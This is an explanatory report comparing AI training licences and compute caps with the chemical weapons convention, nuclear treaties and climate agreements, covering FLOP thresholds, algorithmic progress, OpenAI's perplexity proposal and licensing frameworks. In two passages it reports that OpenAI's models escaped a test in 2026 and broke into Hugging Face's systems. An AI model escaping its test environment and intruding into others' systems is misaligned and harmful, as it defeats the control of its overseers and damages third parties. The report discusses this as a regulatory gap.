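# Can licensing and training limits for AI work without global coordination? A comparison with chemical arms control and climate agreements

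## The question, and the treaties it is compared with

Governments that want to slow or control the development of powerful AI can require a permit for training, the stage at which developers create an AI model, or forbid training above a certain size. Both ideas entered public debate in 2023. Critics soon objected that under either rule, training would move to places the rule didn't cover. They argued that the rule would therefore be useless, or worse, unless every country able to do the work accepted it and let others check. Whether that objection holds depends partly on facts about computers and partly on what states have managed to agree about other dangerous things, such as nerve gas, nuclear warheads and the gases that warm the climate.

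### Training runs, compute, licences and caps

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers that start out close to random. Before people use the model, it goes through a training run, in which computers repeatedly pass text or other data through it and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. A training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

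Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, lists three inputs to training: data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and computing power, or "compute". Baker considers compute the easiest for a state to control. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count, track and withhold them, and very few firms make the advanced ones. A July 2023 CyberScoop article, *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, calls data and algorithms "essentially impossible to control".

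The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 chips, and each performs 10^15 operations a second. Running without a break for 100 days, they perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If a law applied only to runs above a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it would not cover this run, but it would cover a 120-day run on the same chips. Some threshold is probably unavoidable, since, as Baker observes, smaller systems are unlikely to pose significant risks and nobody proposes to regulate every student's experiment.

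A training limit can require a licence above the threshold, or it can be a cap that nobody may exceed. A licence is an authority's permission, with conditions attached, to do something that is otherwise illegal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for licensing on 16 May 2023. He proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could withdraw the licence from a developer who broke safety standards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for a cap that March in an article for *TIME*. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) excerpts the article, which proposes a worldwide limit on the compute that anyone, including armies and governments, may use to train a model. The limit would be lowered over the years as training methods became more efficient.

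Licensing requires a regulator competent to judge each developer, because two companies that plan identical training runs may get different answers if one has better security or a better record. Enforcing a cap requires only a count, and the cap treats careful and careless developers alike. The two can overlap in practice, because an authority that refuses every licence application has in effect imposed a cap. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) suggests that regulators tend to err towards refusal, citing nuclear power, new medicines and housing in San Francisco.

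Either kind can also operate between states. Baker describes a treaty under which a government would have to notify the other parties, or get approval from them or a treaty body, before a large training run began on its territory. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that such a regime could license the data centres and, in return, give participating countries easier access to very capable models for peaceful uses.

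### The proposals of 2023 and the case against them

The argument began with a proposal more modest than a licence or a permanent cap. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It had 27,565 signatures by early May. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all key actors, but they did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time.

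Yudkowsky's proposals for enforcement alarmed many readers. He argued that states should track every advanced chip sold, immediately make agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside those agreements.

That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, organised a written debate on whether to press for a pause. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects the essays. Alexander, who summarised them in October, reports that all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause could work and whether it would do good.

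Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, made the most direct case against limits without global coordination in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose argued that a real pause would require every government with some potential to develop powerful AI to sign, and thought this highly unlikely because each country would gain a great deal by staying out, or by signing and carrying on in secret. A pause in some Western countries was more realistic, but Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would then rent computers abroad over the internet. The researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would invest more to leap ahead, and their progress would set a deadline for the others to end the pause.

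Belrose also argues in the essay that if a pause left chip-making alone, AI might improve in a sudden and dangerous jump when the pause ended. By the essay's figures, the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so after a ten-year pause the same money would buy sixteen times as much.

Three days later, Matthew Barnett's essay "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause" considered the opposite case, in which the limit holds. Barnett worried that a temporary moratorium could become a lasting one. He argued that keeping it in place for decades would require very strong global coordination, probably a world government, because any country that abandoned it could become immensely rich. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive even though most governments would like to eliminate them. As training became cheaper, the authorities would also have to monitor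 smaller and smaller computers. Barnett was more open to licensing, at least for deploying powerful systems. Quintin Pope, another participant, feared above all that AI would concentrate power, and opposed rules that would leave that power with a few supposedly safer companies.

Together, the essays argue that a partial limit would let AI development move to places the limit doesn't cover, and that a complete limit would require powers nobody should want a government to have. Belrose believed both claims and added in a note that either would be reason enough to oppose a pause.

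### The argument in five premises

No participant set out the whole argument step by step, but the objections can be combined to form it. Each premise is followed by the section that tests it.

1. A limit that binds only some developers moves the work elsewhere. (See "How licensing would work, inside a country and across borders".)
2. So every state capable of training frontier models must join. (See "Why climate agreements have struggled, and what made the ozone treaty different".)
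3. Since each member gains by cheating, each must be able to check the others, and to respond when it finds a violation. (See "How compliance would be checked: chemical plants and data centres" and "What happens when a state breaks the rules".)
4. Such checking needs surveillance powers and mutual trust that past regimes reached only under special conditions. (See "How much surveillance this takes, and what it exposes".)
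5. Those conditions are absent for AI. (See "Why states gave up chemical weapons, and whether the same reasons apply to AI" and "What the United States and China have agreed, and what a limit would require of them".)

If all five are true, training limits cannot work without a degree of global coordination that is out of reach.

The first premise only weakly supports the second. A limit can achieve something even if some work moves abroad, just as a tariff can raise revenue despite smuggling. Alexander describes a strategy that needs no agreement from other countries. If the leading country is two years ahead of its nearest rival, it can pause for slightly less than two years, spend the time on safety research and still finish first. This would be a training limit that works for a while without global coordination, though the country would need to know the size of its lead, which is hard,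 and would gain only a fixed amount of time.

Another reply is that one country's example could influence others. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered a US moratorium on training runs above a compute threshold. He was hopeful that even if it began with weak enforcement at home and no sign of progress abroad, both would improve, because the moratorium would show other governments how seriously the United States took the danger. He had "very low confidence" in this judgement. Belrose expected other governments to see the moratorium as an opportunity instead. Both predictions are about how rivals respond to restraint, and the history of arms control and climate policy contains evidence on that.

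The number of states that count as capable also matters. In 2024, Baker found that the frontier of the industry was in a small number of countries, and thought that a few of them could agree much faster than the whole world could, provided that they let others join later. Belrose expected the limit itself to increase the number of capable states, because a pause among the leaders makes catching up more attractive to everyone else.

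The sceptics of 2023 disagreed about what would go wrong with the third and fourth premises. Barnett and Belrose feared that enforcement would become too strong. Alexander found this implausible. He argued that global treaties usually fail because states do not sign them or because they do not work, and that even voters who dislike AI would drop a ban once it interfered with their laptops. David Manheim, who favoured a moratorium, replied to Belrose that most treaties do some good without achieving everything their authors wanted, and that none had yet led to global tyranny.

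The comparison with other treaties depends mostly on the fifth premise. Belrose argued that the ban on chemical weapons is no precedent, because advanced AI would have far more military and economic value than poison gas. The political scientist Robert Trager made the more general claim to CyberScoop in 2023 that major powers have never agreed to limit the development of a technology that they considered very important to their security and for which they had no military substitute. Yudkowsky answers that a weapon that kills its owner has no military value, so every state has a selfish reason to stop. That may be right, but it helps only if governments believe it, and Belrose doubted that every government could be persuaded.

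Algorithmic progress is a further difficulty, outside the chain. Improved methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and this would continue even if every state joined and none cheated. Alexander points out that a rule about large computers stops working once a laptop is enough to reach that capability. The section "What a training limit counts, and how long the count stays useful" deals with this problem.

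### The treaties

Participants in the 2023 debate were already arguing from history. Gerald Monroe took the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that a pause was impossible. Manheim disagreed, pointing to arms limitation treaties and to the fact that fewer states have nuclear weapons than might otherwise have them. Manheim also cited the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and Alexander cited the Kyoto Protocol on climate as an example of failure.

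The **Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)** bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires states to destroy those they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, adopted the text on 3 September 1992, and states began signing it in Paris in January 1993 (OPCW, 2018). The CWC entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Arms Control Association counts 193 parties. Israel has signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

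**The nuclear agreements** include the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970, and is meant to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. About 190 states belong to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites. The nuclear agreements also include those between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to limit or reduce their own arsenals, from the first in 1972 to New START, which ran from 2011 to February 2026.

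**The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)**, which bans germ and toxin weapons, was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The UN disarmament office's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) reports 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed.

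**The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement** are both meant to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. States adopted Kyoto in 1997, and it took effect in 2005 with binding targets for industrialised countries only. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2012. States adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and it took effect in 2016. Each party is expected to set its own target, with the shared aim of holding warming well below 2°C. Nearly all states are members, but the United States left for the second time in January 2026.

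**The Montreal Protocol** phases out the manufacture and use of substances that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. States agreed on it in 1987, and it entered into force in 1989. Every UN member state has ratified it.

AI has no counterpart to any of these treaties. As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the size of a training run. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap training. Developers and governments have made voluntary pledges, and the United States and China are holding talks.

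## What a training limit counts, and how long the count stays useful

A rule about the size of a training run needs a number that a developer can work out beforehand and an inspector can check afterwards. The FLOP total suits both purposes, because it follows from four facts about the computers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × time

A chip's peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations it can perform each second. For Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used since 2023, it is about 10^15. Developers never get all of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40% is a realistic share for a large run. At that share, sixteen H100s, enough to fill two ordinary servers, perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They need about 18 days to reach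 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. With 100,000 H100s, a developer reaches 10^26 in about a month.

An inspector can also estimate the total from the model's size and training data. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives a total of about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, and that many chips running at 40% of peak speed would need about 69 days to do this training. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the training dates can therefore check what a developer reports about the model.

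A threshold that treats all operations alike will be off by about a factor of two, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer who switches to the less precise 8-bit arithmetic can perform twice as many operations in the same month without necessarily getting a better model.

### The lines drawn so far

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

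California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations, counting later adjustments to the model as well as the original training run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

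Neither law forbids training runs, however large. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty that would ban the largest ones. Anyone could do a run below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government would have to report the run to the treaty's agency before it began, and the run could go ahead if the agency neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned unless the treaty's executive council granted an exception by a two-thirds vote.

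| Line (FLOP) | Rule | What crossing it triggers | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft treaty | Report before the run starts | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft treaty | Ban | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification, testing, incident reports | 50 years | 3 days |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Public safety reports, incident reports | 500 years | 29 days |

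OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would therefore forbid any training run more than about three times as large as GPT-3's. The draft is meant to stop progress at the frontier, while the European and Californian laws are meant to identify the few developers worth monitoring.

A threshold determines only who must comply. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the incident, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

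### How a fixed line ages

A fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that this compute falls by a factor of about six each year. Old and new models had few tests in common, so to compare them the researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

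At that pace, a capability that takes C operations today will take C / 6^t after t years. One that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need 10^25 in about 15 months and less than 10^24 in about 2.6 years. After a little over five years it would need 10^22, which sixteen H100s can perform in 18 days. These figures are sensitive to the rate. Work from 2024 by some of the same researchers put the gain at nearly threefold a year, which would stretch the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 to about four and a half years. The researchers also acknowledge that the single scale is a simplification, because one model may be better at programming and another at interpreting images.

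Figures from Anthropic also suggest that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss much of the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, although the law was written with companies like Anthropic in mind. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Four days before this disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25, arguing that leading models take about 10^27. EconoTimes' *David Sacks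 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he expected a cutoff that low to burden small developers and favour rich ones.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public because it assumes inspectors would already be watching every group of computers large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, that assumption may fail early. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so repeating it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Another commenter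 concluded more narrowly that secret projects are easier than Plan A's designers supposed, and that a pause therefore cannot last as long. That conclusion seems right to the extent that the numbers hold, but Nesov's are an outsider's guesses.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Training budgets have grown, so ordinary commercial models eventually cross a threshold that legislators meant for exceptional ones. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that such forecasts may be too high. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expected it to cover only 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit a licensing office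 with a small staff, but a moving threshold would be useless as a cap because it rises whenever somebody trains a larger model.

Capability also comes from work done after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch's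 own index began to grow almost twice as fast.

SB 53 counts the operations spent on reinforcement learning, and the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower cap of 10^23 operations on training that builds on an existing model. Neither counts the compute a reasoning model uses while working for users. A developer barred from training a larger model can still run an existing one for longer on each task or run many copies of it, either of which can improve the results.

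Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then test those models to decide what precautions they need. Unlike a capability test, the filter lets a regulator act before the run starts, when stopping it is cheap, and check compliance against chip purchases and electricity use without seeing the model. It also exempts almost everyone, because few organisations can afford a run near the threshold.

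Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. The sixfold estimate covers a period when nobody restricted those experiments, so an agreement that limited the total compute available for research would probably slow the progress that makes its own threshold obsolete, though by how much is unknown.

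The filter argument works better for a licence than for a cap. If a licensing threshold is slightly too high, the regulator misses a few models until somebody lowers it, whereas a cap that is too high permits what it was meant to prevent. A cap must therefore start low and keep falling, as Yudkowsky proposed, and each reduction covers more of the small computers that Barnett worried about monitoring. Algorithmic progress forces these reductions, so the fourth premise of the sceptics' argument, about surveillance, becomes harder to answer each year a cap lasts.

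### OpenAI's alternative: perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring the model instead of the computers. His paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Better models have lower perplexity. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The average of −ln p over the whole text is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

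Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. In it, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

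A perplexity limit is attractive because it does not loosen as pretraining methods improve. If a developer finds a way to make the same predictions with a sixth of the compute, the model's score stays the same distance from the limit. OpenAI's published scores for 13 models, which it measured on a sample of its own code, show how much this can matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from then on, seven times as fast.

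The earlier part of that record counts against the proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025, including its first reasoning models. Mowshowitz mentions doubts about the data, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period and the test sample was small.

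Kaplan makes the same objection using Anthropic's figures. The measure ignores reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of current models' capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan adds that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

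Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A model that can never produce the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, which makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data. It might also be unclear what counts as cheating when a developer has an honest reason to change its methods.

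Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models both give the same word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 2.77 per token, but if the second splits it in two, the average is 1.39. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would place Anthropic's closer to any shared limit, as Davidmanheim notes. An evaluator can fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test text.

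Larsen and colleagues take the build-up of unused methods more seriously. Under a perplexity limit, researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit then ended, one company broke it, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. Belrose made this argument about chips in 2023, and training methods, at sixfold a year, accumulate much faster than the chip improvements Belrose had in mind. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because the delay has value and a crude standard can improve, but they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

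Perplexity is harder to verify than FLOP, which matters more in an agreement between rival states than among companies in one country. An inspector can estimate FLOP from outside the model. To measure perplexity, the inspector has to run the model on text its developer has never seen, and be sure that it is the real model. Researchers can forecast the perplexity of a planned training run fairly well, but the forecast depends on the developer's own methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Other proposed measures have the same problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. An evaluator would need to work inside the company to confirm any of these.

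### How the chemical weapons treaty draws its line

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) faced a similar problem. Any list of forbidden chemicals would be out of date as soon as a chemist made a new one, and many ingredients of nerve gas have everyday uses. The negotiators solved this by separating the ban from the list.

The treaty's ban depends on purpose. Any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes counts as a chemical weapon, and so do its ingredients, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, also covers chemicals that nobody has yet invented.

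The lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go.

| Category | Examples | Quantity at which duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close relatives, with few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | A research laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year without declaring it; a whole country may hold no more than 1 tonne |
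| Schedule 2: chemicals with some commercial uses | BZ (an incapacitating agent); thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks | 1 kg a year for BZ, 100 kg for the other toxic chemicals listed, 1 tonne for ingredients |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes a year at one plant, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

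The quantities rise as the chemicals become less dangerous and more useful. The last row covers factories because of what they could make. A plant that handles phosphorus compounds for pesticides has much of the equipment needed to make nerve agents, so governments declare it even if it has never produced a listed chemical. A large data centre is comparable because it could train a model above the limit, even if it has never done so.

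In March 2018, assailants in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The treaty's schedules did not list Novichoks. Using one as a weapon was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, but governments had no routine duty to declare them. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them to Schedule 1. Russia made its own proposal, and the members agreed on both in November 2019. The additions, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in June 2020.

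The change took 20 months from proposal to effect, which was tolerable because the ban applied throughout. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about twentyfold in 20 months. A treaty that only prohibited training above a FLOP threshold would, for that whole period, allow developers to stay under the threshold while reaching capabilities it was meant to prevent. The MIRI draft allows the treaty's technical secretariat to change the thresholds, and the European Commission can change the EU's without a new act of parliament, but in California the legislature has to amend the law.

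AI is also straining the chemical schedules. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that their drug-design software had generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours, including VX and previously unknown compounds. No committee could list them all, but the schedules don't have to be complete, because the treaty's general purpose criterion also covers unlisted toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons. In 2025 the OPCW, which implements the treaty, formed a temporary working group of scientific advisers on AI. The group's work continued into 2026 and covers both the new risks and the ways AI might help inspectors.

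### Whether a ban on AI could depend on purpose

Legislators can ban particular uses of AI by purpose, and the EU's AI Act forbids several, such as systems that score citizens on their social behaviour. A ban on training is harder to write this way, because the people who most want one mainly fear an accident. Anyone stockpiling sarin wants to be able to use it, or at least to threaten to, but the developers of a model that escaped human control would probably have built it for medicine, programming or profit. A rule that allowed all peaceful purposes would therefore exempt them.

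The amount of compute used in a training run also reveals less about its purpose than the amount of a chemical does. The CWC's wording about types and quantities gives inspectors something to check, since no hospital or factory needs five tonnes of sarin. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP is consistent with almost any purpose, lawful or not.

An AI treaty could borrow the CWC's structure but define what it bans by capability instead of purpose. Its parties would agree not to create systems with certain capabilities, whatever the method or amount of compute. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence is a short version of this. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. A ban worded this way would cover methods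 nobody has invented yet, just as the CWC covers future poisons.

A ban on capability lacks a test. Chemists can measure the toxicity of a new compound on a tiny sample, long before anyone makes a dangerous amount. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and Pachocki admits in his own proposal that he doesn't know what the next stretch of the perplexity scale will bring. A developer could break the ban without knowing it, and rival governments could disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed the line. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how weak a ban by purpose can be on its own. It has a general purpose criterion much like the CWC's but no schedules, declaration quantities or inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

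Combining a compute threshold with a test of capabilities is more promising than using either alone. The EU's AI Act begins to do this by letting the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or reach match those of models above that threshold. An international version would prohibit dangerous capabilities in general terms, use a low and adjustable FLOP threshold to decide which training runs governments must declare, and cap training compute far enough below the dangerous level to allow for surprises. The parties would still need to agree on who judges a model's capabilities, and that body would need much closer access to the models than counting chips requires.

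## How licensing would work, inside a country and across borders

Under a licensing system, a government office or evaluators it trusts would judge each powerful model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a system close to this for the United States in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He modelled it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines may fly them and can ground them later. Outside experts would test the largest models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, gives the details.

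### One model's path through the system

The framework covers a developer that trains models above a compute threshold and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that rented enough chips for one very large training run would be exempt until its income or spending passed one of those limits.

The developer could start a training run of any size without permission, once it had published a safety framework explaining how it evaluates risks and decides what to release, and had protected its models against theft. Amodei's system therefore controls release, and a country that wanted to license training would have to add a step. The developer might tell the authority how much compute it planned to use, which data centre it would use, how it would secure the run and what result it expected. The authority could then refuse,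 approve, or approve on condition that the developer stop for tests along the way. It would have to decide from a forecast, because the model would not yet exist to be tested.

Before release, the developer would test the model for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, escape from human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish the methods and results in a document called a system card. Passing would depend on the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. A model able to explain how to make a pathogen more deadly could still pass if it reliably refused to do so.

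At least one independent evaluator would then check the developer's account. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models, question staff and publish a review saying where they disagreed. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that private firms should take over testing only gradually, with government approval, as a healthy market for it develops. States have differed on whether to require outside evaluation. Illinois kept the requirement, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators removed it from drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

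After release, the developer would certify each year that it had followed its safety framework. It would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

The agency could act on any of four grounds: the required documents are missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways lawmakers could restrain the agency, such as making it go to court for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

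The comparison with the FAA fails in one important way, because the FAA must approve an aircraft design before it flies, whereas under Anthropic's framework developers can release a model unless someone stops them. Too few staff would therefore mean that models go out unchecked, rather than wait for approval as aircraft designs do. Scott Alexander's worry that regulators tend to refuse applies to systems like the FAA's, while Anthropic's framework would tend to allow too much.

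The power to block a model's release also cannot stop harm the model causes before then. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the break-in. Anthropic's framework relies on reports for models used only inside a company, and the remedies it lists concern deployment.

### From disclosure to permission

Existing rules and proposals differ mainly in who, if anyone, can stop a model.

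| Rule | Main duty | Who can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside audit | Nobody outside the company | Signed September 2026; voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Nobody; fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Periodic outside evaluation | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Draft; Anthropic promised changes in October 2026 |
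| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation by licensed firms, for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | In the House of Representatives; not passed |
| EU AI Act | Notify, test, reduce risks and report incidents | The European Commission, which can also fine | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| China's registration rule | Security assessment before public launch | The regulator, by withholding registration | In force since August 2023 |

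SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose similar paperwork, but their penalties differ greatly. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

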